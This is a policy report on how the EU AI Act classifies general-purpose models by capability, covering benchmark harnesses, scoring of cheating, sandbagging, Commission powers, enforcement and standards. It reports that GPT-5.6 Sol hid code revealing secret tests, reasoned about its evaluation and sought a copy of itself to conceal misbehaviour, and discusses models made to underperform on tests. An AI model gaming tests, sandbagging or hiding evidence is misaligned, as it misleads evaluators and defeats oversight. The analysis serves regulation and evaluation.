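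Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page gives the 99.9% result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The newer model is still far ahead, but the same mistake could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

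A common harness is the natural starting point for classification, and ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare providers like for like. But a common harness can lower some models' scores more than others'. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, so a harness that discards it tests them in conditions they were not trained for. This might lower their scores much more than those of another company's model.

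A provider could argue that memory features belong to the product, whereas Article 51 classifies the model. This argument has some merit, especially for elaborate software that solves part of the task itself, but it is less persuasive for settings that the provider offers to every customer who uses the model. The two ARC-AGI-3 results therefore strengthen the case for collecting a provider's best score alongside one from a common set-up. A provider that advertises a score of 99.9% should also have to explain why a much lower figure is the right one for its notification.

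### When a model cheats

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
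|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

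The choice between the 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures could change GPT-5.6 Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

Each of the three methods affects the estimate. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

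The strict count is the best starting point for an ordinary comparison of capabilities, because a successful cheat does not show that the model can do the task. But a provider should not be able to use the strict count to argue that its model is below the threshold. If the cheating attempts could change the result, testers should close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. Cheating can also be evidence of capability, since a model that gets around a test's protections may have skills relevant to cyber offence.

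METR notes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same scoring rule and still get different results.

### Deliberate underperformance

Developers are usually under pressure to get high scores, because customers and investors see them. A provider that wants to stay out of the upper tier has an incentive to score low.

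Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, takes little technical effort. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, who instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models did so and still performed normally on harmless tests. The researchers could also fine-tune models to hide particular capabilities or to reach a chosen score.

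Aiming for a chosen score is especially useful to a developer when the scoring formula is published. In the worked example of the JRC formula, the invented model A scored 2.05. Its developer could bring that just below GPT-4o's 0.99 by lowering the result on each of the four benchmarks by about 10.5 points, and no single result would look strange by itself.

The experiment shows that a developer could make a model underperform, but not that models do so on their own initiative. The models tested are now more than two years old.

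Whether a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, depends partly on whether it can tell the test from ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and reports "substantial situational awareness". OpenAI also shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR gives no figure for how often the model recognised a test. The cheating METR describes would have raised the model's score, and METR reports no attempts to lower it. So there is evidence that a current model has some of the abilities that sandbagging would require, but not that it has used them to sandbag.

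METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported such open misbehaviour. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. To rule this out, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not give them.

### The JRC study's remedies for gaming

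The JRC study by Hobbhahn and colleagues considers how a provider could cheat by making a model worse at the benchmarks or by testing a capable model badly. It does not deal separately with a model that underperforms without the provider's involvement, and most of its remedies work less well in that case.

| Remedy | If the developer lowers the score | If the model lowers its own score |
|---|---|---|
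| Fixed test protocol | Useful for question sets, less so for agent tests | Little use, since the model can follow the protocol and still answer badly |
| Hidden test questions | Useful if the developer trained the model to fail the public ones | Little use if the model recognises the type of test |
| Ban on training on test questions | Useful if someone can detect a breach | No use, since there may be no breach |
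| Damage to the provider's reputation | Useful if customers see the same score as the regulator | No use if the developer does not know |
| Precedence for the regulator's result if it is substantially better | Useful | Useful only if the regulator gets more out of the model |

A hidden test set has to be fairly large. In the example above, the developer lowered its model's GPQA-diamond score by 10.5 points. With 198 hidden questions of the same difficulty, a gap that large between the public and hidden results would only just exceed what chance could produce. With only 50, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 15 points, so the test would often miss the manipulation. The regulator would also need outside experts to check the hidden questions, given how many errors Epoch AI found in FrontierMath.

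Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to "actively train" on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal breaches. But this ban would not cover accidental exposure. All three models that OpenAI tested for exposure to SWE-bench Verified had been trained on some of its problems or solutions, and a developer can collect such material unintentionally when gathering public code.

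Giving precedence to the regulator's result is the strongest remedy against a dishonest provider, because the provider then no longer benefits from a bad test. As written, the rule applies only if the regulator gets a "substantially better" result with the same methods that the provider claims to have used. The study does not specify how much better. On GPQA-diamond, a gap of less than 10 points between two single runs could be chance, at least if nobody compares the answers question by question. The rule also does not specify what happens if the regulator gets a better result with different methods, such as a better harness.

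If a model may be holding back on purpose, testers have to look beyond its answers. They can read its written reasoning for signs of this, as METR could with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this works only as long as the reasoning accurately reflects the model's intentions. OpenAI avoids training its models on how their reasoning looks, to avoid teaching them to hide their intentions. Testers can also give a copy of the model extra training on similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than such training would normally explain.

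Training compute provides a rough external check on a measured score. If a model scores far below others trained with similar compute, the developer may have trained it inefficiently, the test may have gone wrong, or something may have held the score down. The gap doesn't identify the cause, but a regulator can use it to decide which scores to investigate.

### What a score can support in a legal decision

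A score can be enough to decide a clear case. OpenAI's o3-mini scored more than two points above GPT-4o on the JRC scale, a gap too large to be sampling error. The regulator would still want to confirm the result on questions the model had not seen in training. A very low score needs more care. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last in the same study only because it kept running out of tokens. Before a regulator treats a low score as clear, someone should read a sample of the answers and check that the model was able to finish them.

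Mistral Large and Qwen-2.5 72B would be borderline cases if GPT-4o were the reference model. More questions and a paired comparison could narrow the margin of error, but some models will still fall within it. The outcome should then depend on who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model is over the compute threshold must "manifestly" call the presumption of high-impact capabilities into question, and a score within the margin of error does not do that. Such a score is equally weak support for the Commission if it wants to designate a model below the threshold, so it would need other evidence under Annex XIII.

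A score justifies only further investigation when results differ widely between two harnesses or between public and hidden questions, or when they depend on how testers count cheating. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, not on any of its three estimates. With the same evidence, the AI Office would have good grounds to ask for the transcripts and repeat the affected tasks, but not to classify the model using an estimate of 11.3 or 270 hours.

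## Who has the power to decide

The AI Act gives several bodies a role in judging whether a provider's score is good enough. The provider assesses its own model first. The Commission can then overrule the provider, change the rules for everyone or run its own tests, subject to checks by other EU institutions and the courts.

| Decision-maker | What it can do | Legal force | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
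| Provider | Judge whether its own model meets the capability condition | None for anyone else, and a wrong judgement can lead to a fine | The Commission |
| Commission, by delegated act | Change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, update the designation criteria | Binds every provider | Parliament, Council and the EU courts |
| Commission, by guidelines | Explain how it reads the Act and will enforce it | Does not bind providers or courts | The EU courts, when a provider challenges a decision |
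| Commission, by designation | Put a particular model in the upper tier | Binds the provider | The EU courts |
| AI Office, by evaluation | Choose tests and run them on a model | The provider must give access, but the result does not itself classify the model | The AI Board, which it must consult, and the EU courts |
| Scientific panel | Alert the AI Office to a model | Advice only | The Commission, which decides whether to act |
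| Parliament or Council | Block a delegated act | Final for that act | Nobody in the ordinary course |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Interpret the Act and annul Commission decisions | Binds everyone | Legislators, who can amend the Act |

### Setting a method for every provider

The Commission could use a delegated act to name the benchmarks, reference model and test set-up that every provider would have to use. Parliament or the Council could reject the act but not rewrite it. Under the EU treaties, rejection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a contested method could take effect despite considerable opposition. Either institution can also take away the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

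The Commission can issue guidelines faster because no other institution can block them. Guidelines don't bind providers, but EU courts have long held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without good reason. For now, the guidelines tie the duty to notify to compute, so a company with a very capable model just under 10^25 FLOP could defend itself well against a fine for failing to notify. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

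Whether the Commission sets out its method in a delegated act or in guidelines could decide a court case. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the supervisory fees that Meta and TikTok owed under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the fee decisions themselves, and the court held that it belonged in a delegated act. A provider could make a similar argument if the Commission classified its model using a formula that appeared only in guidelines. The comparison isn't exact, because the Digital Services Act expressly calls for a delegated act on how to calculate the fees, while Article 51(3) of the AI Act calls for one on benchmarks only "when necessary".

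### The threshold review in 2026

The Commission also decides when to use these powers. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a report by the news service MLex on an internal Commission note from February. In the note, the Commission put procedural rules for enforcing the obligations on general-purpose models at the top of its list of priorities. It adopted those rules in July. It also prioritised the review of the compute threshold, but moved the criteria for systemic risk and other items down the list. It was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026.

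That order makes administrative sense, since the Commission needed procedural rules before it could run evaluations or impose fines. But it doesn't settle which capability tests are appropriate, and a review of the compute threshold could set a new number without settling that either. The criteria for systemic risk are presumably those in Annex XIII, which the Commission needs for models below the compute threshold.

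Outside experts, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter and some governments had called for the threshold to be updated, but by April the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi reported at the time that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold in the coming months.

The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although the European Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof". If the Commission adopted a delegated act to change it in December 2026, the act would have to wait for the normal objection period to end in March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for an extension.

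### Designation and qualified alerts

Designation lets the Commission act on one model without changing the rules for the rest. It also reverses the burden of proof. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to show that the model does not belong in the upper tier, while the Commission has to justify putting a smaller model there. The smaller model's provider does not have to prove anything at first, but staying silent would be unwise because the Commission would then decide on whatever evidence it had.

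The scientific panel is supposed to help the Commission find models with systemic risk. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give reasons, but the Commission does not have to follow it. The panel cannot demand access to a model, but it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Otherwise, it would have to rely on public evidence, such as published scores or its members' own tests of publicly available models.

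The panel has only recently started work. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that its 60 independent experts had held their first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met again on 23 November, in Brussels and online, which was the first time members had met in person.

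Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 do not link to such a list or name any designated model. A list would be useful even if the Commission had not designated any models, because it should also include those that count as having systemic risk due to their compute.

### How the AI Office can test a model

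Article 92 left the details of evaluations to later rules. These are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation gives the Commission very broad access. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, it can ask for:

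- the model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline, and it may set minimum speeds so that the provider can't slow the tests down. The provider must also ensure that no technical limits materially impede "an appropriate evaluation". The regulation does not define "appropriate" or set rules for choosing benchmarks, eliciting capabilities, scoring cheating or reporting uncertainty, so the AI Office can choose its own method each time.

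The Commission can also keep that method largely hidden during testing by requiring the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects secret questions and makes it harder for the provider to adjust its model in response. But the provider may then not know which prompts the evaluators used, or whether the evaluators ran into the kind of fault that ruined DeepSeek-R1's score in the JRC study.

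Outside experts can run the tests for the Commission. The Commission can find them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or appoint them directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, at previous appointments, and at contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced testers, since many work with AI companies, but the regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts into account.

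A provider can object to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. There is no equivalent procedure for objecting to a test.

### One disputed model, from notification to court

The earlier example shows how these powers work together. In it, a model just over the compute threshold scores 135 on the Epoch index, above GPT-4o but far below the leading models.

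The provider is the first to judge whether a method is appropriate. It chooses how to calculate the model's training compute and notifies the Commission if the model is over the threshold. If the provider wants to contest the classification, it bears the burden of proof and chooses which benchmarks to submit and how to run them.

Contesting the presumption also gives a provider a reasoned Commission decision that it can challenge in court. A provider that notifies the Commission and accepts the result has no decision to ask a court to annul, because the capability route doesn't require one.

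The Commission now judges the provider's evidence. If it doubts the scores, it can ask for transcripts, and if those are not enough, the AI Office can consult the Board and test the model itself. The AI Office, rather than the provider, then chooses the method. Suppose the AI Office confirms the score of 135, and the Commission compares the model with GPT-4o and sends the provider a draft rejection. The provider can reply that GPT-4o is more than two years old and that nobody had published it as the reference. At this stage, however, the Commission that proposed the rejection also decides whether to accept the provider's arguments.

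If the Commission confirms the rejection, the provider has two months to bring an action for annulment in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. It has to comply with Article 55 in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision. The provider must show that the Commission made a mistake of law, procedure or assessment. It can also argue that any delegated act behind the decision is unlawful.

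EU courts review questions of law more closely than complex technical assessments. They interpret the law for themselves, so they would decide whether "most advanced" can include a model from 2024. On complex technical assessments, they usually intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error. In the *Tetra Laval* merger case of 2005, the Court of Justice said that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Under that standard, the Commission could probably defend a choice between two reasonable harnesses, but it would have much more trouble defending a score from a benchmark with broken tasks or a ranking based on a gap smaller than the margin of error.

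The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, so the General Court's assessment of the benchmark results would normally be final. Such cases often take well over a year. By then more capable models would have been released, so a judgment would probably come too late to matter much for the model in dispute. Other providers would benefit more, because they would learn what the Commission has to prove.

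To fine a provider that had ignored Article 55 while contesting its classification, the Commission would have to set out preliminary findings and prove the breach. The provider would then have at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It would receive the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see unredacted documents, but they would have no right to see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

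The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, this period starts when the breach ends. The period pauses while a case is before the EU courts. Under Article 101 of the Act, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so they have more control over its amount than over the technical assessment behind it.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. The evidence for that finding could be much thinner than a court would later expect. Where providers need more protection, Recital 164 of the Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance.

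### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office used its formal powers within a month of gaining them. A law-firm article on Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and saw the process from their side, so the first letters may have gone out on the earlier date.

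According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks with the AI Office.

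Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". The heading is a little misleading because, according to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its global turnover for ignoring such a request or answering it incorrectly.

The AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. To decide whom to ask, it must already have had a working view of which models belong in that category, probably from the providers' own notifications. Neither account suggests that it asked companies below the compute threshold to show how their models compare with the leading ones. The first requests therefore concerned whether providers meet their duties, not how models are classified.

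The AI Office's size limits what it can do. In July 2026, a Commission official said the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget. If the upper tier has 15 providers, the current safety team has two or three people for each. That may be enough to read reports and question companies, but fully evaluating even one leading model could occupy much of the team.

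Access to the strongest models has so far come partly through negotiation. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had offered access in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating its type and scope. US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models complicated the talks. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA.

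ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra much faster. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, and a week later the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing it too, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

These tests are not known to be Article 92 evaluations. ENISA's job is to help EU institutions and member states withstand cyberattacks, and the Act gives it no role in classifying models. ENISA's results could still be useful to the AI Office as evidence of cyber capability. The long negotiation with Anthropic shows why a binding access decision with a deadline could matter, although such a decision might not help if a foreign government forbade the company to comply.

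### Flexibility and legal certainty

These procedures reflect a dispute about how much the Commission should settle in advance. Those who want it to keep its discretion argue that the field changes quickly. SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful measure of leading models within about two years, and a delegated act that named it could have spent much of that time in drafting and the objection period. A published scoring formula would also make sandbagging easier.

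The AI Office is also under political pressure to act quickly. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

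Providers have good reason to want the test in advance, because they must plan for the costs of the upper tier and risk a large fine if they misclassify a model. EU law also requires rules that impose burdens to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects. Courts accept broad terms if a company can work out their meaning with expert advice, but no adviser could tell a provider whether its model must be within 15 or 20 points of the leader. Providers therefore have the stronger argument on the reference model and the margin.

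The Commission has so far given companies certainty only about when they must notify it, which they can work out from their compute. It has kept its discretion over rebuttals and designations.

The Commission could update the test often and still let providers know the rules in advance. It could publish a dated edition every six or twelve months, specifying the reference model, the margin and the set-up, and judge each model by the edition in force when its provider notified the Commission. Hidden questions and the AI Office's own tests would make it riskier for a provider to aim for a score just below the threshold.

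Adopting each edition by delegated act seems feasible every year, but the objection period makes it impractical every six months. Alternatively, the Commission could put the decision rule in a delegated act and the list of benchmarks in guidelines. But after the Meta and TikTok judgment, a provider would have a serious argument that a list capable of changing the outcome also belongs in the delegated act.

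A court ruling on a contested classification would settle how much of the method the Commission must put in binding law. Providers could get practical answers sooner if the Commission published its first decisions on rebuttals and explained which model it used for comparison, how large a gap it required and why it trusted the scores.

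## Whether standards could fix the methods

The Commission can ask Europe's standards bodies to write the details of a test, and a company that follows the resulting harmonised standard gains a legal advantage. The EU has done this for high-risk AI systems, with long delays, but not for general-purpose models. Even if it did, the wording of Article 40 suggests that a standard could settle how to evaluate a model under Article 55 but would only inform what counts as "appropriate" under Article 51.

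### How a harmonised standard comes about

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), specifying which legal requirements the standard should cover.
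2. Experts write the standard by consensus. For AI, they work in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, and they join it through their national standards bodies.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. From then on, a provider that follows the standard counts as meeting the duties it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

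The Commission has limited influence over the content of a standard. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write the text. The Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the standard follows EU procedure and meets the legal requirements. It can, however, refuse to publish the standard's reference. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

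### What Article 40 leaves out

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption for general-purpose models covers the obligations in "Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3". The article does not mention Section 1, which contains the classification rules.

| Part of Chapter V | Content | Can a standard give a presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 (Articles 51 and 52) | Classification, notification, rebuttal and designation | No |
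| Section 2 (Articles 53 and 54) | Duties of all providers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| Section 3 (Article 55) | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Yes |

The omission is probably deliberate, because the European Commission's *Article 41* page shows the same limit for common specifications, technical rules the Commission can adopt if the standards process fails. The omission also makes some sense, since a provider can conform to a duty to test its model but can't really conform to a definition of high-impact capabilities. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Article 52 also imposes a duty on providers to notify the Commission.

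Suppose a provider in the upper tier tests its model for cyber risks exactly as a published standard requires. The Commission would then have to prove that the evaluation falls short of Article 55, at least on the points the standard covers. The provider later trains a smaller model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses the same test procedure to argue that this model is not among the most advanced. The only presumption that applies to this argument is the one based on compute, which works against the provider.

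The standard would still help in the second case. The Commission could hardly dismiss the scores as badly measured if the provider had used a procedure the Commission had approved. But the Commission could accept every score and still reject the argument, because the standard would not name a reference model or a margin.

The Commission could close this gap by naming a standard in a delegated act under Article 51(3), which would make the method binding on every provider. The act would need to name a dated edition. Otherwise, a committee of outside experts could change which companies are in the upper tier by revising the standard.

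Common specifications would not close the gap, and the Commission cannot yet adopt them for Article 55 because it has not requested a standard for general-purpose models. Even after a request, it could adopt them only if no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable period and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, neglected fundamental rights or delivered something that doesn't match the request.

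### Where the work stands in late 2026

The Commission's 2023 and 2025 requests for standards cover only high-risk AI systems. They span ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Commission sends its first request, before the Act's adoption |
| 2025 | It replaces this with a request based on the final Act |
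| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They publish EN 18286, on quality management |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first standard to give a presumption under the Act |

Work on the standards was already slow in 2024, when the Joint Research Centre reported that the experts often struggled to agree on what each standard should cover. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to speed up the work, including a small group to finish drafting six of the most delayed standards.

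EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls a "significant milestone", does little for general-purpose models. It specifies how a provider of AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, which applies to high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert says the standard enters into force on 14 October 2026, about three years after the original request.

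The standards on accuracy and robustness will be hard to transfer to general-purpose models, although they may seem closer to model evaluation. According to the European Commission's request, the legal requirements apply in light of a system's intended purpose. A tool that ranks job applications has such a purpose, so a tester knows what a correct result would look like. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and Article 51 requires a judgement about its capabilities as a whole.

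The Commission is delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose AI models so that it can test the Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. As a result, no harmonised standard exists for the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 requires.

Work outside the EU does not fill the gap yet. CEN has an agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that lets it adopt international standards in full, and the European Commission prefers to build on them where possible. But the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, had different goals and definitions from the Act's, so it requested a new European standard. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and recommends that organisations measure risks,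 but does not prescribe particular tests. Either document could help a company organise its evaluations, but the AI Office could not use either to determine whether two companies' scores are comparable.

### The taskforce proposal

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wanted a different body to write the rules. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a group of vetted independent experts within the institutions that the Act created. The paper's workshop abstract gives three criteria for a good evaluation: robustness, reproducibility and interoperability. The full paper has four, apparently because it divides robustness into internal and external validity, and it uses "portability" for roughly what the abstract calls interoperability.

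The Code of Practice also bases "scientific rigour" on internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and defines them very similarly. Paskov and colleagues give examples of why they matter. Scores on the science benchmark GPQA varied noticeably over ten runs with the same prompt. Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing its safeguards through cheap fine-tuning, so the result gave little information about the risk from a model that anyone can download.

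The Code's definition of rigour does not include portability. An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own hardware without rebuilding it. This matters under the Act because the provider, the AI Office and the Commission's outside experts may all need to test the same model. Paskov and colleagues point to existing software that helps, such as UK AISI's Inspect and METR's Task Standard, but consider it only a starting point.

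The taskforce would publish updated evaluation standards, for example every twelve months. It would also approve outside evaluators and would audit tests run by providers, evaluators and the AI Office. Paskov and colleagues suggest putting it in the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of the industry, or in the Act's advisory forum, which can include companies and has CEN as a permanent member. They think either body would be better placed than CEN and CENELEC to draw on the AI Office's access and expertise.

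Standards from such a taskforce would not give providers a presumption of conformity, because Article 40 reserves that for harmonised standards. But they could also cover matters outside Sections 2 and 3. The scientific panel's tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating capabilities and advising on classification, so a method from the panel could inform both classification under Article 51 and model evaluation under Article 55. Paskov and colleagues would have the taskforce work on methods and leave the classification advice to the panel.

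In February 2026, Christoph still described the taskforce, which is separate from the Code's Signatory Taskforce, as a proposal. Other groups have taken on some of its proposed work. The AI Office is developing its own scoring system for outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group outside the EU institutions, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

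### Whether different teams get the same result

A standard is only useful if two competent teams that follow it get similar results. Government testers have begun to examine this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore.

The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third round in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), that round tested AI agents. One part tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and the other tested cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part.

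The main lesson was that small changes in an evaluation's design can significantly affect the results. The exercise is evidence that protocols need to be detailed, but weaker evidence that detail is enough, because the Commission's summary gives no figures for how closely the teams agreed. It also shows that the AI Office has practical experience of testing agents alongside other institutes.

Even under a perfect protocol, laboratories' results would differ somewhat. Suppose two laboratories each run the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond three times on the same model. If the model gets about half of them right and the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 5 percentage points between the laboratories' averages. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by ten points, twice that amount, and a standard that fixed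 the settings could remove much of a gap like that.

The problem is larger for agent tests, which usually involve few attempts. If a model can complete a simulated attack half the time, one laboratory could easily record three successes in ten and another seven. Each would need about 190 attempts to bring the expected gap within ten percentage points. At UK AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt, that would cost each laboratory around $16,000. Standard-setters would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the task and software, or accept that a single laboratory's result is only approximate.

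Since the third round, the network has been working towards written guidance. Christoph reports that participants in its late 2025 workshops increasingly agreed on basic principles, but not on how flexible reports should be or how to assess whole systems. The UK, which is coordinating the network in 2026, has promised to document best practice that year.

### The case for standards now

Christoph recommends summarizing each European evaluation in a common format that lists the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the risks covered. A regulator outside Europe, such as one in Tokyo, could then decide whether the evidence was good enough to reuse, without repeating the test, and companies would not all have to use the same test.

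A standard would also reduce legal risk. A provider that follows the Code must still be able to show that it meets Article 55, whereas one that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet it. Small companies could benefit most, because they have fewer lawyers and evaluation specialists to defend a method of their own.

Opponents can cite Paskov and colleagues, who warn that rigid standards could hold back better methods, add paperwork that discourages new evaluators and create a false sense of security. A standard that named SWE-bench Verified could have been out of date before publication, because the benchmark was useful for only about two years and the first harmonised standard took about three. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in early 2027 and the work took as long, the first one would arrive around 2030.

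Late standards also cause trouble for any law that depends on them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the delay in standards was one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models applied on time, partly because the Code was available in place of standards.

These objections apply mainly to a standard that names benchmarks or sets pass marks. They are weaker against one that covers sample sizes, margins of error, record-keeping and report formats, which change much more slowly. A narrow standard of this kind would have legal value because Article 40 allows a presumption of conformity based on part of a standard. The Commission would have to define its scope carefully, or a provider might present a well-documented but weak test as proof that it had met Article 55.

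### Who writes the standards

Industry influence is harder to deal with, because a weak standard is worse for the AI Office than no standard. A provider has to justify its methods if there is no standard, but once a weak one is approved, the AI Office has to prove that a provider that followed it still broke the law.

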